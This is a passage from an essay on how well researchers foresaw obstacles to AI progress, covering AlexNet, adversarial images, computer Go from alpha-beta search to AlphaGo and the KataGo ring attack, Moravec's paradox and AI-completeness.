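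That made progress hard to forecast. In 2011, good researchers disagreed about whether vision needed better outlines, three-dimensional models, more built-in knowledge or more examples, and each had a respectable argument. Yudkowsky's point that outsiders can't tell which expert has the right theory fits this case well, even though some people did know what was missing.

Overcoming a correctly named obstacle didn't immediately produce the milestone either. LeCun's network was already learning its own features in 1989, 23 years before AlexNet.

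### Who blamed data and computing power

A few people said before 2012 that a lack of examples and computing power was holding back machine vision. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that a severe shortage of computing power was distorting AI research and making some of its problems impossibly hard. Geman and colleagues identified the shortage of examples but thought it was permanent. ImageNet's creators evidently thought it could be overcome, since they spent years collecting and labelling millions of pictures while most researchers were working on better algorithms.

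*A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms* (2009), from the same research circle as the test with cars and planes, explained that when a vision model failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked a fundamental idea or had the right parts but was too small, badly tuned or undertrained. People now argue about AGI in nearly the same terms. The paper's researchers used graphics cards and PlayStation 3 consoles to test thousands of model variations.

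Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland came closest to a correct forecast. In 2010 they trained an old-fashioned neural network to read handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.35%, a record at the time. They wrote that all they needed was many layers, many units in each layer, lots of deformed training images and graphics cards. Apart from the convolutional filters, this is close to the recipe for AlexNet. The next year, a convolutional network from the same group beat people at recognising German traffic signs.

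Digits and traffic signs are much simpler than photographs of 1000 kinds of object, so it was still reasonable in 2011 to doubt that the recipe would work on the photographs. But the public evidence suggested that it would.

Data and computing power were not enough without a method that could make use of them. The runner-up in 2012 had the same 1.2 million photographs as AlexNet. Programs with hand-designed features had won the contest in 2010 and 2011 with errors of 28.2% and 25.8%, so two years of work had brought only a small improvement. The large drop came with AlexNet, which combined the data with a suitable method. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, likewise attributes the rise of neural networks to the combination of huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

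It is debatable whether AlexNet's method was a new idea. Convolutional networks and backpropagation dated from the 1980s, and AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's zip-code network, so its success looks like a result of scaling. Dropout and the rule that sets negative totals to zero were recent additions to this kind of network. They helped a good deal, but few people would call them fundamental. People with the "no blockers" view can therefore fairly claim image recognition as a case where the basic ideas had been around for decades, although it took those decades to find out that they were the right ones.

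### What AlexNet left unsolved

Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, complained in an essay that same autumn that labelling a photograph is a long way from understanding it. A network could recognise a person and a piano without being able to tell whether the person was playing the piano or delivering it. Systems have improved greatly since, but in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only four points out of ten for visual processing.

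In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues also discovered a weakness that none of the earlier lists had mentioned. They could fool AlexNet by making changes to a photograph that were too small for a person to notice. They altered photographs of a school bus, a temple and a dog, among others, and the network labelled every one an ostrich.

These are called adversarial images, and the method for making them is closely related to backpropagation. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. Changing thousands of pixels very slightly, each in the direction that makes "ostrich" more likely, can change the answer a lot. The same altered picture will often fool a different network too.

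Dreyfus came closest to anticipating the problem of adversarial images. He thought people ignore irrelevant noise, and that to match them, a machine would have to tell essential features from accidental ones. An adversarial image contains accidental changes that a network treats as essential. Mitchell describes a related problem called shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, for instance by relying on a statistical pattern in its training data that has nothing to do with the object. She wrote in 2021 that researchers still didn't fully understand where these weaknesses came from and disagreed about whether more layers and data would fix them.

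The best-known defence is to make adversarial images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computation and works only partly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that, on a standard test with small pictures in ten categories, the best networks got nearly all of the ordinary pictures right, but the most resistant one got only 74% right once an attacker had altered them. They estimated that people would get about 90% right, missing the rest because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed what they were supposed to. In early 2025 Javier Rando and three other security researchers wrote that progress had been slow even on toy problems like this one, and that the same questions were harder to answer for large language models.

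Dreyfus had therefore identified a real difference between people and machines, but he was wrong that it would keep digital computers from recognising varied patterns. In 2015 a program beat the human error rate on the ImageNet contest, even though it was easy to fool. Waymo's driverless taxis also drive successfully in traffic, though they use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras. A weakness that only an attacker is likely to exploit has little effect in a contest with no attackers, but it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a network to check faces at a border.

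## What stood in the way of computer Go

Programmers first tried to win at Go with the methods that had worked for chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon had shown why chess was hard by calculating that no machine could work through all the possible continuations of a game, since each move allows dozens of replies and each reply dozens more. For the next thirty years people disagreed about how to get around this.

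Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the engineers behind Deep Blue, describes the disagreement over how chess programs should search in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). Many early researchers wanted a program to consider only moves that would make sense to a person, but no program of this kind got past the level of an average tournament player. In the late 1970s, a program from Northwestern University did better by trying every legal move and looking as far ahead as it had time for. Running on a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players two classes above it. Each extra turn of lookahead added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games out of five against a previously equal opponent.

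A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning made this feasible. Suppose the program has already found a move that leaves it slightly ahead. If it then finds a reply to a second move that would leave it behind, it can ignore all the other replies to that move. With 38 legal moves per turn, looking 12 turns ahead means examining about 10 billion billion positions, and good pruning cuts this to a few billion.

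Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Hsu thought its rule for scoring a single position was probably no better than a middling amateur's judgment, but it scored so many positions that this hardly mattered. It looked far enough ahead to beat Kasparov without working through all the continuations, which was the obstacle Shannon had named.

### Why the chess recipe failed

In Go, players take turns placing stones on empty points, and the stones never move afterwards. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty point touching it. A group that encloses two separate holes is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent can't fill both at once. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

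*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) puts the number of possible moves per turn at about 200 in Go and 37 in chess. Looking four turns ahead therefore means considering 1.6 billion sequences in Go and about 1.9 million in chess. A Go game also lasts around 300 turns, and a stone placed near the beginning can decide a fight hundreds of moves later.

Nobody had a good evaluation function for Go. The best ones known judged positions at the level of a beginner. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting pieces. In Go, counting territory can be misleading about who is ahead, because the player with less territory often has stones that are better placed to win more later.

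Hsu pointed out that a program can't even count the stones until it knows which groups are alive. Settling this for one group might take a search of 1,000 to a million positions. A typical game can have more than ten doubtful groups at once, and whether one lives may depend on whether its neighbours do.

Computer Go improved slowly in the 1990s. Each year the best program played three young players, starting with extra stones on the board as a handicap. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, a program first won with 17 extra stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997. People rarely give each other more than nine, and by 2000 no program had won with nine. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, who wrote the paper at the end of 2013, thought the main obstacle to chess-style search had been the lack of a fast but reasonable evaluation function. Müller had written about the same obstacle in 2002.

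### Random games instead of judgment

In 1993 Bernd Brügmann wrote a program that judged a move by playing many random games from that point and counting how many it won. It was weaker than the ordinary programs of the time, so for years hardly anybody followed it up. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined random games with a search tree, and the result was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

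1. It starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves it has recorded, for both players, until it reaches a position it hasn't stored yet.
2. It adds that position to its tree.
3. It plays the rest of the game with more or less random moves.
4. It notes who won and updates the record of every stored position it passed through.

The program has to decide which moves are promising. If it always picks the move with the best record so far, it may give up on a good move that was unlucky in its first few games. If it tries all moves equally, it wastes most of its time on bad ones. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a formula that balances the two:

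score = W / N + C × √(ln T / N)

N is the number of simulated games that began with the move, W is how many of them the program won, T is the total number of simulations from the position, and C is a constant the programmer chooses. The first term is the move's win rate, and the second is a bonus that is large for moves the program has hardly tried.

Suppose C is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. It tried move A 80 times and won 48, so A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. It tried move B 20 times and won 10, so B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program therefore tries B next, even though A has the better record. If B keeps winning half its games, its bonus shrinks, and after about 20 more tries the program goes back to A.

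When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most simulated wins, or the one it tried most often. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why it doesn't simply choose the move with the highest success rate. A move that won 7 of 10 simulated games has a higher rate than one that won 65,000 of 100,000, but the second is much safer.

With enough simulations, a program using this formula will find the best move, but this can take an extremely long time. In practice, the bonus mattered less than one might expect. When evaluating a move, a program called MoGo also counted the results of every simulated game in which that move was played later, which gave it far more data on each move. Gelly and his colleagues found that with this extra data, MoGo played best with C set to zero, which removed the bonus.

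MCTS works for Go because scoring a finished game is easy. Peter Norvig of Google, quoted in *Notch one more for computers*, said that nobody can stop a Go game after twenty moves and be certain who is winning, so the program plays on to the end, when the winner is certain. Programmers still couldn't write a good evaluation function, a rule for judging a position halfway through a game, but with MCTS they no longer needed one.

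Go programs became much stronger after MCTS was introduced. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, with each step worth about one handicap stone. Before MCTS, the strongest programs on a popular Go server were ranked 6 kyu. The program Zen reached 4 dan by 2012 and 6 dan by late 2013. On a small 9-by-9 board, the program Fuego beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap in 2009. On the full board, the best programs still needed a handicap of about four stones against a top professional.

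### What the simulations got wrong

Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud listed four kinds of position in which MCTS usually failed.

The first involves symmetry. In a capturing race, two groups surround each other and each player tries to be first to fill the last empty points around the other's group. If a group has eight such points left, it often makes no difference which one the opponent fills next. A person sees this at once and just counts the points, but a program spends its time comparing equally good moves, so it doesn't look far enough ahead to find out who wins.

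Programs also had trouble when several fights affected each other. Couëtoux and his co-authors illustrated this with a game that Lee Sedol won in 2003. Lee chased some of his opponent's stones diagonally across the board, although even a weak player could see that they would escape. His opponent had to answer each move, and the stones played during the chase reversed the result of a fight in the opposite corner.

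Another difficulty was knowing when to leave a fight and play somewhere else. Many programs favoured moves near the opponent's last one, which is usually sensible, but strong players constantly compare how urgent different parts of the board are. They can remember what they worked out about one corner while they think about another, whereas MCTS had to work it out again each time the position changed.

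The last weakness was in judging long-term effects. Go has a rule against immediately retaking a single stone if that would repeat the previous position. A player who wants to retake it must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, so threats are worth saving. MCTS programs tended to use them up early for a gain of a point or so. They did this because their simulated games contained so many blunders after the first few moves that the programs couldn't recognize a mistake if its harm came much later.

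These are good examples of named hurdles. They date from before AlphaGo, each refers to a recognisable kind of position, and a Go player could check whether a program still got it wrong. In these positions, according to Couëtoux and colleagues, "increasing the computational power does not improve the outcome". They also published results for MoGo, in which one copy of the program ran twice as many simulations per move as the other:

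| Simulations per move for the weaker copy | Wins for the stronger copy, 9 by 9 board | Wins for the stronger copy, 19 by 19 board |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 90.5% |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 84.5% |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 80.2% |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 58.5% |

On the full board, doubling the number of simulations helped less and less as that number grew. A copy of the program with 2,000 simulations had a 90% chance of beating one with 1,000, but a copy with 512,000 had only about a 58% chance of beating one with 256,000. The table doesn't show which positions caused this, so the results are consistent with the claim about the four weaknesses but don't prove it.

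### Ten programs and 48 positions

Huang and Müller tested the claim more directly in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*. In 2012 and 2013 they collected ten leading programs and gave them specially designed positions on the 9 by 9 board. They started with 1,000 simulations per move and doubled the number repeatedly up to 128,000.

In 15 of the positions, White had two groups that a competent player could easily keep alive but that often died in random play. Black had already lost, so a program playing Black should have estimated its chance of winning as close to zero. Huang and Müller explain why its estimate might be too high. If each group survives in 60% of the simulated games, both survive in only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). White needs both to survive, so the program gives Black a 64% chance of winning a lost position.

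The same thing had happened in a real game in 2010, when the program Fuego played Black against a human expert. Fuego estimated its chance of winning at close to 50% for thirty moves after its opponent could see that the game was decided.

Only seven of the programs could report their estimates, and most of them put Black's chances above 50% in more than half of the positions. Fuego's estimates never fell below 30%, even with 128,000 simulations. Huang and Müller then made one of White's two groups completely safe, so that only the other was in doubt. Several programs, including Fuego, did much better, which suggests that having two fights at once was the problem.

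The other 33 positions contained a seki, a standoff in which neither player can attack without losing their own stones. Random play handles seki badly because one side eventually attacks by mistake. Fuego failed about half of these tests, but Zen and a program called Steenvreter solved all 33, The Many Faces of Go solved 32 and Crazy Stone solved 30. The programmers of those four programs had put much more knowledge of Go into the simulated games.

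Extra simulations made little difference in the seki positions, except for the program Aya, which improved from 27 to 32. So the claim that more computation wouldn't help was mostly right for this type of position. Zen, whose simulations were slow but full of Go knowledge, did by far the best on the two-group positions too, so it was already clear that such knowledge would help.

In 2013, Couëtoux and his co-authors concluded that the main obstacle was getting human expertise into the program. Programmers had to write much of it by hand, and strong players often can't say what they know. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who has worked on game programs for decades, gave this as his reason for having expected slow progress. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls that experts would tell him one side had "better shape" but couldn't explain or measure what they meant.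 The 2013 conclusion counts as naming the obstacle in advance, but Levy's account doesn't, because he published it in 2016, after AlphaGo's first win against a professional.

### Learning the moves

Researchers could get round this bottleneck by training a neural network on experts' games, which didn't require the experts to explain anything. Researchers had been training networks for Go since at least 1994, but the early ones learned by playing against themselves. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a small convolutional network on experts' moves instead. It correctly predicted an expert's next move 34.6% of the time, which matched the best methods of the day but wasn't enough to play well.

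Two groups tried much larger networks in December 2014. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported networks that predicted up to 44.4% of expert moves. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported one that predicted 55%. A member of the second team, a 6 dan amateur, predicted about 52% on a sample of the same positions.

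Maddison's team trained a network on 29 million positions from 160,000 games played online. For each position, the network received the locations of the stones and a few simple facts, such as how many empty points touched each group, and learned to give a probability to every possible next move. Most of the games were between players who weren't especially strong, so the researchers also gave the network each player's rank. During play, they set the rank to 9 dan, which made the network noticeably stronger than setting it to 1 dan.

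Larger networks played much better. A network with three layers and 16 filters in each layer won 3% of its games against GNU Go, an older program without MCTS. Increasing the filters to 128 per layer raised this to 62%, and increasing the layers to twelve raised it to 97%. The largest network played the move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead, yet it roughly matched MoGo running 100,000 simulations per move. It won only about one game in nine against the strongest version of the program Pachi.

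Maddison and colleagues wrote that Go positions were so hard to evaluate that many researchers had concluded a program could never learn to do it. They wrote that their network suggested otherwise, but they also found that it sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group was alive. They thought Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) handled this kind of problem well, so they proposed combining it with the network.

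Several of the people who had described the obstacles were now working to remove them. Huang, whose tests had shown how badly programs misjudged two groups at once, had moved to DeepMind. David Silver, one of Gelly's co-authors, had also moved there and went on to lead the AlphaGo project. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet.

### How AlphaGo worked

*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes two networks that work with Monte Carlo tree search. One of them, the policy network, suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from human games, until it correctly predicted the player's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had it play thousands of games against versions of itself, and used reinforcement learning to make the moves that led to wins more likely. After this, it could beat the best existing Go programs without using search.

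The value network estimates the probability that a player will go on to win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on positions from games AlphaGo had played against itself, each labelled with the eventual winner. Silver and Hassabis say people had believed such an evaluation function was impossible for Go.

During a game, AlphaGo builds a search tree in the same way as earlier MCTS programs. But the bonus for trying a move depends on the probability the policy network gives that move, so the program barely searches most of the 200 or so possible moves. When the search reaches a new position, the value network estimates who will win. AlphaGo also plays out a quick simulated game from there and averages the result with the value network's estimate. A later version, from October 2017, learned entirely from games against itself and did not use these simulated games.

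AlphaGo won all but one of about 500 games against other programs, and beat them even after giving them four free moves at the start. It lost only the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol. In May 2017, according to *Computer Go*, AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

### What became of each hurdle

| Hurdle | Named by | Year | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
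| Programs can't judge a position quickly and well | Müller | 2002 | Bypassed by simulated games in 2006, cleared by the value network in 2015 |
| There are too many possible moves to search | Hsu | 2007 | Bypassed by a policy network that picks out likely moves |
| Programmers can't get experts' knowledge into a program | Couëtoux and colleagues | 2013 | Bypassed by learning from games |
| Programs waste time on equivalent moves in capturing races | Couëtoux and colleagues | 2013 | Probably cleared for ordinary games |
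| Programs misjudge several fights at once | Huang and Müller | 2013 | Probably cleared for ordinary games |
| Programs don't know when to play elsewhere | Couëtoux and colleagues | 2013 | Probably cleared for ordinary games |
| Programs miss long-term effects | Couëtoux and colleagues | 2013 | Probably cleared for ordinary games |
| Networks misjudge whether large groups are alive | Maddison and colleagues | 2014 | Left standing in unusual positions |

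The "probably" is needed because a match result can't settle each of these questions separately. A program that regularly wasted its threats or lost track of two fights would be very unlikely to beat Lee Sedol in four games out of five, but a program that did beat him could still have failed some of Huang and Müller's positions.

In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search let Go programs work without a good evaluation function, which took them from weak to very strong amateur play. But they didn't beat the best professionals until AlphaGo's value network provided one. In 2010, someone could reasonably have concluded that evaluation no longer mattered, but they would have been wrong about what it took to beat Lee Sedol.

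Müller came close to making this mistake. He had written about the missing evaluation function in 2002, but in the summer of 2014 he, Schaeffer and Kishimoto wrote that the best solution was to "skip the evaluation process entirely". They ended their article looking forward to "the triumph of ignorance", meaning programs that could win with hardly any knowledge of the game. Five months later, Maddison's team showed how much a network could learn.

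In hindsight, the four weaknesses from 2013 also look less like separate problems. DeepMind didn't write separate software for capturing races and for saving threats. Most of the trouble came from judging positions by simulated games full of blunders, and once a program could judge positions well, several weaknesses seem to have lessened at the same time. In that sense, the shorter 2002 diagnosis was better than the detailed one from 2013.

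The history of Go gives the "no blockers" view some support, depending on the year. By the end of 2014 all the main parts of AlphaGo existed, but DeepMind still had to improve them, combine them and train them with a lot of computing power. In 1997 nobody had invented Monte Carlo tree search, and neural networks played Go badly. Anyone who said then that Go needed no new ideas would have been wrong about the search method but roughly right about the networks.

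### How long people thought it would take

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast for beating the best players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | A hundred years, maybe longer | At least 81 years too late |
| David Levy | From the mid-1990s | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Possible within ten years | Right, but by a different method |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Maybe ten years | About eight years too late |
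| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | 2014 | Eventually | Right, but without a date |
| Jonathan Schaeffer | January 2016 | Quite possibly within a year or two | Right |

The forecast of a hundred years, which appeared in the New York Times soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, came from Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go but had never built a Go program. People still often repeat it as an example of how badly experts misjudged the game. When George Johnson, the journalist who had interviewed him, asked about the forecast after Lee Sedol's defeat, Hut replied, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, "I was way off, clearly". He had also told Johnson in 1997 that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of the programs, but he couldn't infer from it how fast they would improve.

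Levy is a better example of a mistaken expert. He had correctly predicted that a program would first beat the world chess champion in 1997 and that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994.

Hsu got the date right and correctly named the two main hurdles, the size of the search tree and the difficulty of evaluating positions. But he expected to overcome both with raw speed. He calculated that by about 2017 a purpose-built machine could examine 100 trillion positions a second, hundreds of thousands of times as many as Deep Blue, and that this would be enough to look 12 turns ahead and work out which groups were alive. AlphaGo instead searched thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, according to Silver and Hassabis.

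Hsu also thought that Monte Carlo methods wouldn't play a significant part in beating the best players, so his date looks partly like luck. Like Hsu, ChessBase's *Forget chess* favored speed, arguing that a number-crunching solution would probably come before any breakthrough in imitating human intuition.

Coulom, who invented MCTS and wrote Crazy Stone, knew as much as anyone about the strength of Go programs in 2014. When a Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap, he answered, "I think maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like making predictions. It happened in less than two years. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes the interview, and in the comments a reader called Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning. Another reader answered that people had surely tried lots of buzzwords. Lamb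 had named two of AlphaGo's main components, though he too doubted that they would beat the best existing programs.

Extrapolating the trend in handicaps would have predicted the date better than most of these forecasts. Couëtoux and his co-authors list the handicaps with which programs had beaten professionals on the full board. MoGo won with nine extra stones in August 2008, and Zen won with four in March 2012. At that pace, a program would have beaten a professional without a handicap in about January 2015, roughly nine months before Fan Hui's defeat and fourteen before Lee Sedol's.

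Still, there were good reasons to distrust the line in 2014. The list includes only wins, some from matches in which the program lost other games. No program on it had won with fewer than four stones by the end of 2013, and Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote that progress had slowed. They were right about MCTS with hand-written knowledge, but they could not have known from the handicap records that the method was about to change.

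By January 2016, progress in computer Go had become much easier to forecast. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and Schaeffer told Scientific American that the gap between the program and the top players had "shrunk enormously", though he did not yet consider this a Deep Blue moment. AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol less than two months later was that moment.

### A ring of stones

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a way to beat KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program and much stronger than any human player. KataGo uses policy and value networks with MCTS, like AlphaGo, and learns by playing against itself.

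Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond to a position, and it learned from thousands of games against weaker and then stronger versions of KataGo. Its training took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The first attacker the researchers trained won on a detail of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. They stopped KataGo from doing this and trained another attacker, which exposed a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate fell only one move before it lost the group.

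The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above human level, though amateurs could beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and once won after giving it nine extra stones. People also used the trick to beat other leading programs.

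More search made KataGo less vulnerable to the attacker, but even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a player was using the trick. By May 2023 the original attacker could hardly win. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of its games at the strong setting, using a slightly different version of the trick. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tried three kinds of defence, including a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

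This closely resembles a weakness Maddison's team noticed in 2014, when their network seemed to misjudge whether large groups were alive. The cause may not be the same, since their network made the mistake in ordinary games, while KataGo makes it mainly when a group forms a ring. They hoped adding MCTS would fix the problem. It seems to have done so in ordinary games, but an attacker can steer the game towards positions where the program still makes the mistake.

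Nobody has shown that the 2016 version of AlphaGo had this weakness, because DeepMind never released it for others to attack. If AlphaGo did have it, the weakness had no effect on the match. Strong players rarely surround a ring-shaped group in normal games, and Lee Sedol had no reason to try. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, but nobody seems to have exploited the weakness in it until a computer search found it.

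## Why tractable tasks are hard to tell from unsolved ones

In the 2014 xkcd webcomic "Tasks", a man asks a programmer for an app that can tell whether someone took a photo in a national park. She says it will take her a few hours. He then asks that it also check whether the photo shows a bird, and she says she'll need a research team and five years.

The photo-sharing company Flickr responded with a website that did both. Its engineers had spent about a year training convolutional networks to recognise more than 1000 kinds of thing, including birds. According to explain xkcd's *1425*, they said that the bird half had taken "less than 5 years to build" and was still a hard problem. Ten years after the comic, the programmer Willison (2024) called the bird task "trivially easy" in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*. By then apps could also identify the species. Macaulay Library,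 a wildlife archive at Cornell University, reports that the number of species its photo tools could recognise rose from 400 to over 8,000 in two years, after volunteers drew more than two million boxes around birds in pictures.

The programmer's estimate was better than it looks, because research teams had spent years on the problem. She hadn't noticed that they had done most of the work by 2014, two years after AlexNet. The national park check would also have needed a research team in 1970, but by 2014 it was easy because governments had already launched navigation satellites and somebody had already put the park boundaries on a digital map.

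A task can become easy while a competent person still thinks it is hard. Forecasters would like a rule that sorts tasks by difficulty before anyone solves them, and people have proposed several.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was "difficult or impossible". He thought evolution explained this. Seeing and moving feel effortless because animals have had about a billion years to get good at them, while abstract thinking is still a struggle because people have been doing it for perhaps 100,000 years.

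If this is right, forecasters can expect AI to learn tasks that people find hard before ones they find easy. For example, it should learn to do scientific research before it learns to fold clothes.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would compare how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI. But AI researchers mostly discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, because programmers solve those every day. They also tend to ignore tasks that seem hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because hardly anyone is making progress.

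A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of these groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 100 |

Suppose that, in a set of 400 tasks, AI can easily do half of those that people find easy and half of those that people find hard. How hard a task is for people then doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. But if researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both and the tasks that are hard for both, the remaining 200 all fit Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa.

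Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a single skill that is easy for computers. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which in the 1970s could work out how to stack blocks in a given order. These programs did well only where someone could write down all the rules. Reasoning about an ordinary problem, such as what to do when a tenant stops paying rent, takes common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox usually consider hard for AI.

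Narayanan concludes that the paradox can't predict anything, which may be too harsh. We don't need forecasts for tasks that AI can already do, such as noughts and crosses. The paradox would still be useful if, among the tasks that AI can't do yet, those that people find hard tended to be solved first.

Moravec's paradox has a mixed record on the best-known cases. As Moravec would have expected, a computer beat the world chess champion nine years after his 1988 book, while object recognition didn't improve dramatically until 2012. But people need years of study to play Go well, so Go should also have come early, and it came after image recognition. It is much easier now than it was in 1988 to argue that Go belongs with vision because it depends on seeing patterns. Dreyfus did say in 1965 that Go would need pattern recognition, but he said the same about chess.

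Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, starts from a more modest version, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The modest version is easier to defend but less useful, because no one can use a weak relationship to predict which task comes next. Erdil also speculates about which kinds of work will be hard to automate.

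Moravec based his own 1988 forecast on computing power. He estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion calculations a second and predicted that computers would overtake it in about 40 years. In an interview described in Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he said that AI was broadly on track. But he had expected programmers to write advanced AI as a set of modules, each with its own job, and he hadn't expected neural networks to pass for human in conversation so soon. His paradox didn't predict this, because nearly everyone finds chatting easy.

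### Tasks that supposedly need general intelligence

Researchers sometimes call a task "AI-complete", meaning that any machine able to do it would need about the same general intelligence as a person. Understanding language and understanding pictures are the usual examples. If people could recognise such tasks, they would know which ones machines would learn to do last.

The name comes from a precise idea in computer science. Many puzzles, such as fitting a school's exams into a limited number of time slots so that no pupil has two at once, are "NP-complete". A fast method for any one of these puzzles would give a fast method for all of them, which computer scientists can prove by showing how to translate one puzzle into another.

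Nobody has a similar way to turn a program that recognises birds into one that drafts contracts. People who call a task AI-complete usually mean that they can't imagine a narrow program doing it. Papert had complained that Dreyfus reasoned in the same way.

Douglas Hofstadter reasoned this way about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

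People use general intelligence for nearly everything they do, so their using it for chess doesn't show that chess requires it. Hofstadter's guess that it does was natural, since every strong chess player he knew of could also hold a conversation.

Translation is harder to judge, because the language models that translate well also write code and answer questions about law. Someone who had called translation AI-complete could say that it arrived together with fairly general intelligence, as they expected. But these models still can't do everything on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, so neither translation nor the Winograd schemas that one of Yudkowsky's panellists had chosen can have required all of it.

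### What early successes show

Yudkowsky argues that solved problems give people the wrong idea about unsolved ones because researchers try many tasks, and the ones they finish first are mostly those that turn out to have an easy solution.

Suppose experts expect each of 60 tasks to take 20 years. They are right on average, but the true times are spread evenly between 5 and 35 years. After ten years, researchers have finished 10 of the tasks, which took 7.5 years on average. Anyone who looks only at those will conclude that experts overestimate the time needed almost threefold. But the remaining 50 tasks will take an average of 22.5 years from the start, longer than the experts expected.

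Hofstadter's mistake about chess is weak evidence that people overestimate the difficulty of, say, running a company, because chess may have been one of the ten.

The argument is weaker when a single method solves many tasks. AlexNet showed that large convolutional networks could learn to recognize images, and AlphaGo used the same kind of network. The blog reader who asked in 2014 whether anyone had tried deep networks and reinforcement learning on Go was right to be encouraged by success on other tasks.

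People can also draw the wrong conclusion about a machine from its success. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen describes a "broken inference". A student who talks sensibly about category theory probably understands the mathematical objects well enough to recognise them in an unfamiliar problem and work out what would happen if one of them lost a property. Benson-Tilsen thinks we can't infer this about a language model that produces the same sentences, because developers train models mainly on short, easily scored tasks.

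He also thinks that when a model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more intelligent than they had thought, but fail to conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. He suspects that this is partly why language models impress some people more than image generators do. Nature produces plenty of intricate pictures, such as frost on a window, but until recently any intricate piece of writing was written by a person.

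Tarleton, a commenter on the essay, agrees that the inference doesn't hold but isn't sure what to conclude, because the models often don't behave like someone who lacks understanding either. Demski found that models could explain a whole textbook of category theory without a mistake, which a student who had only memorised some phrases couldn't do.

This makes it risky to forecast from one task to the next. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly write a sensible letter to a landlord, but a model that passes the exam still has to be tested on the letter.

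### Laundry and hit songs

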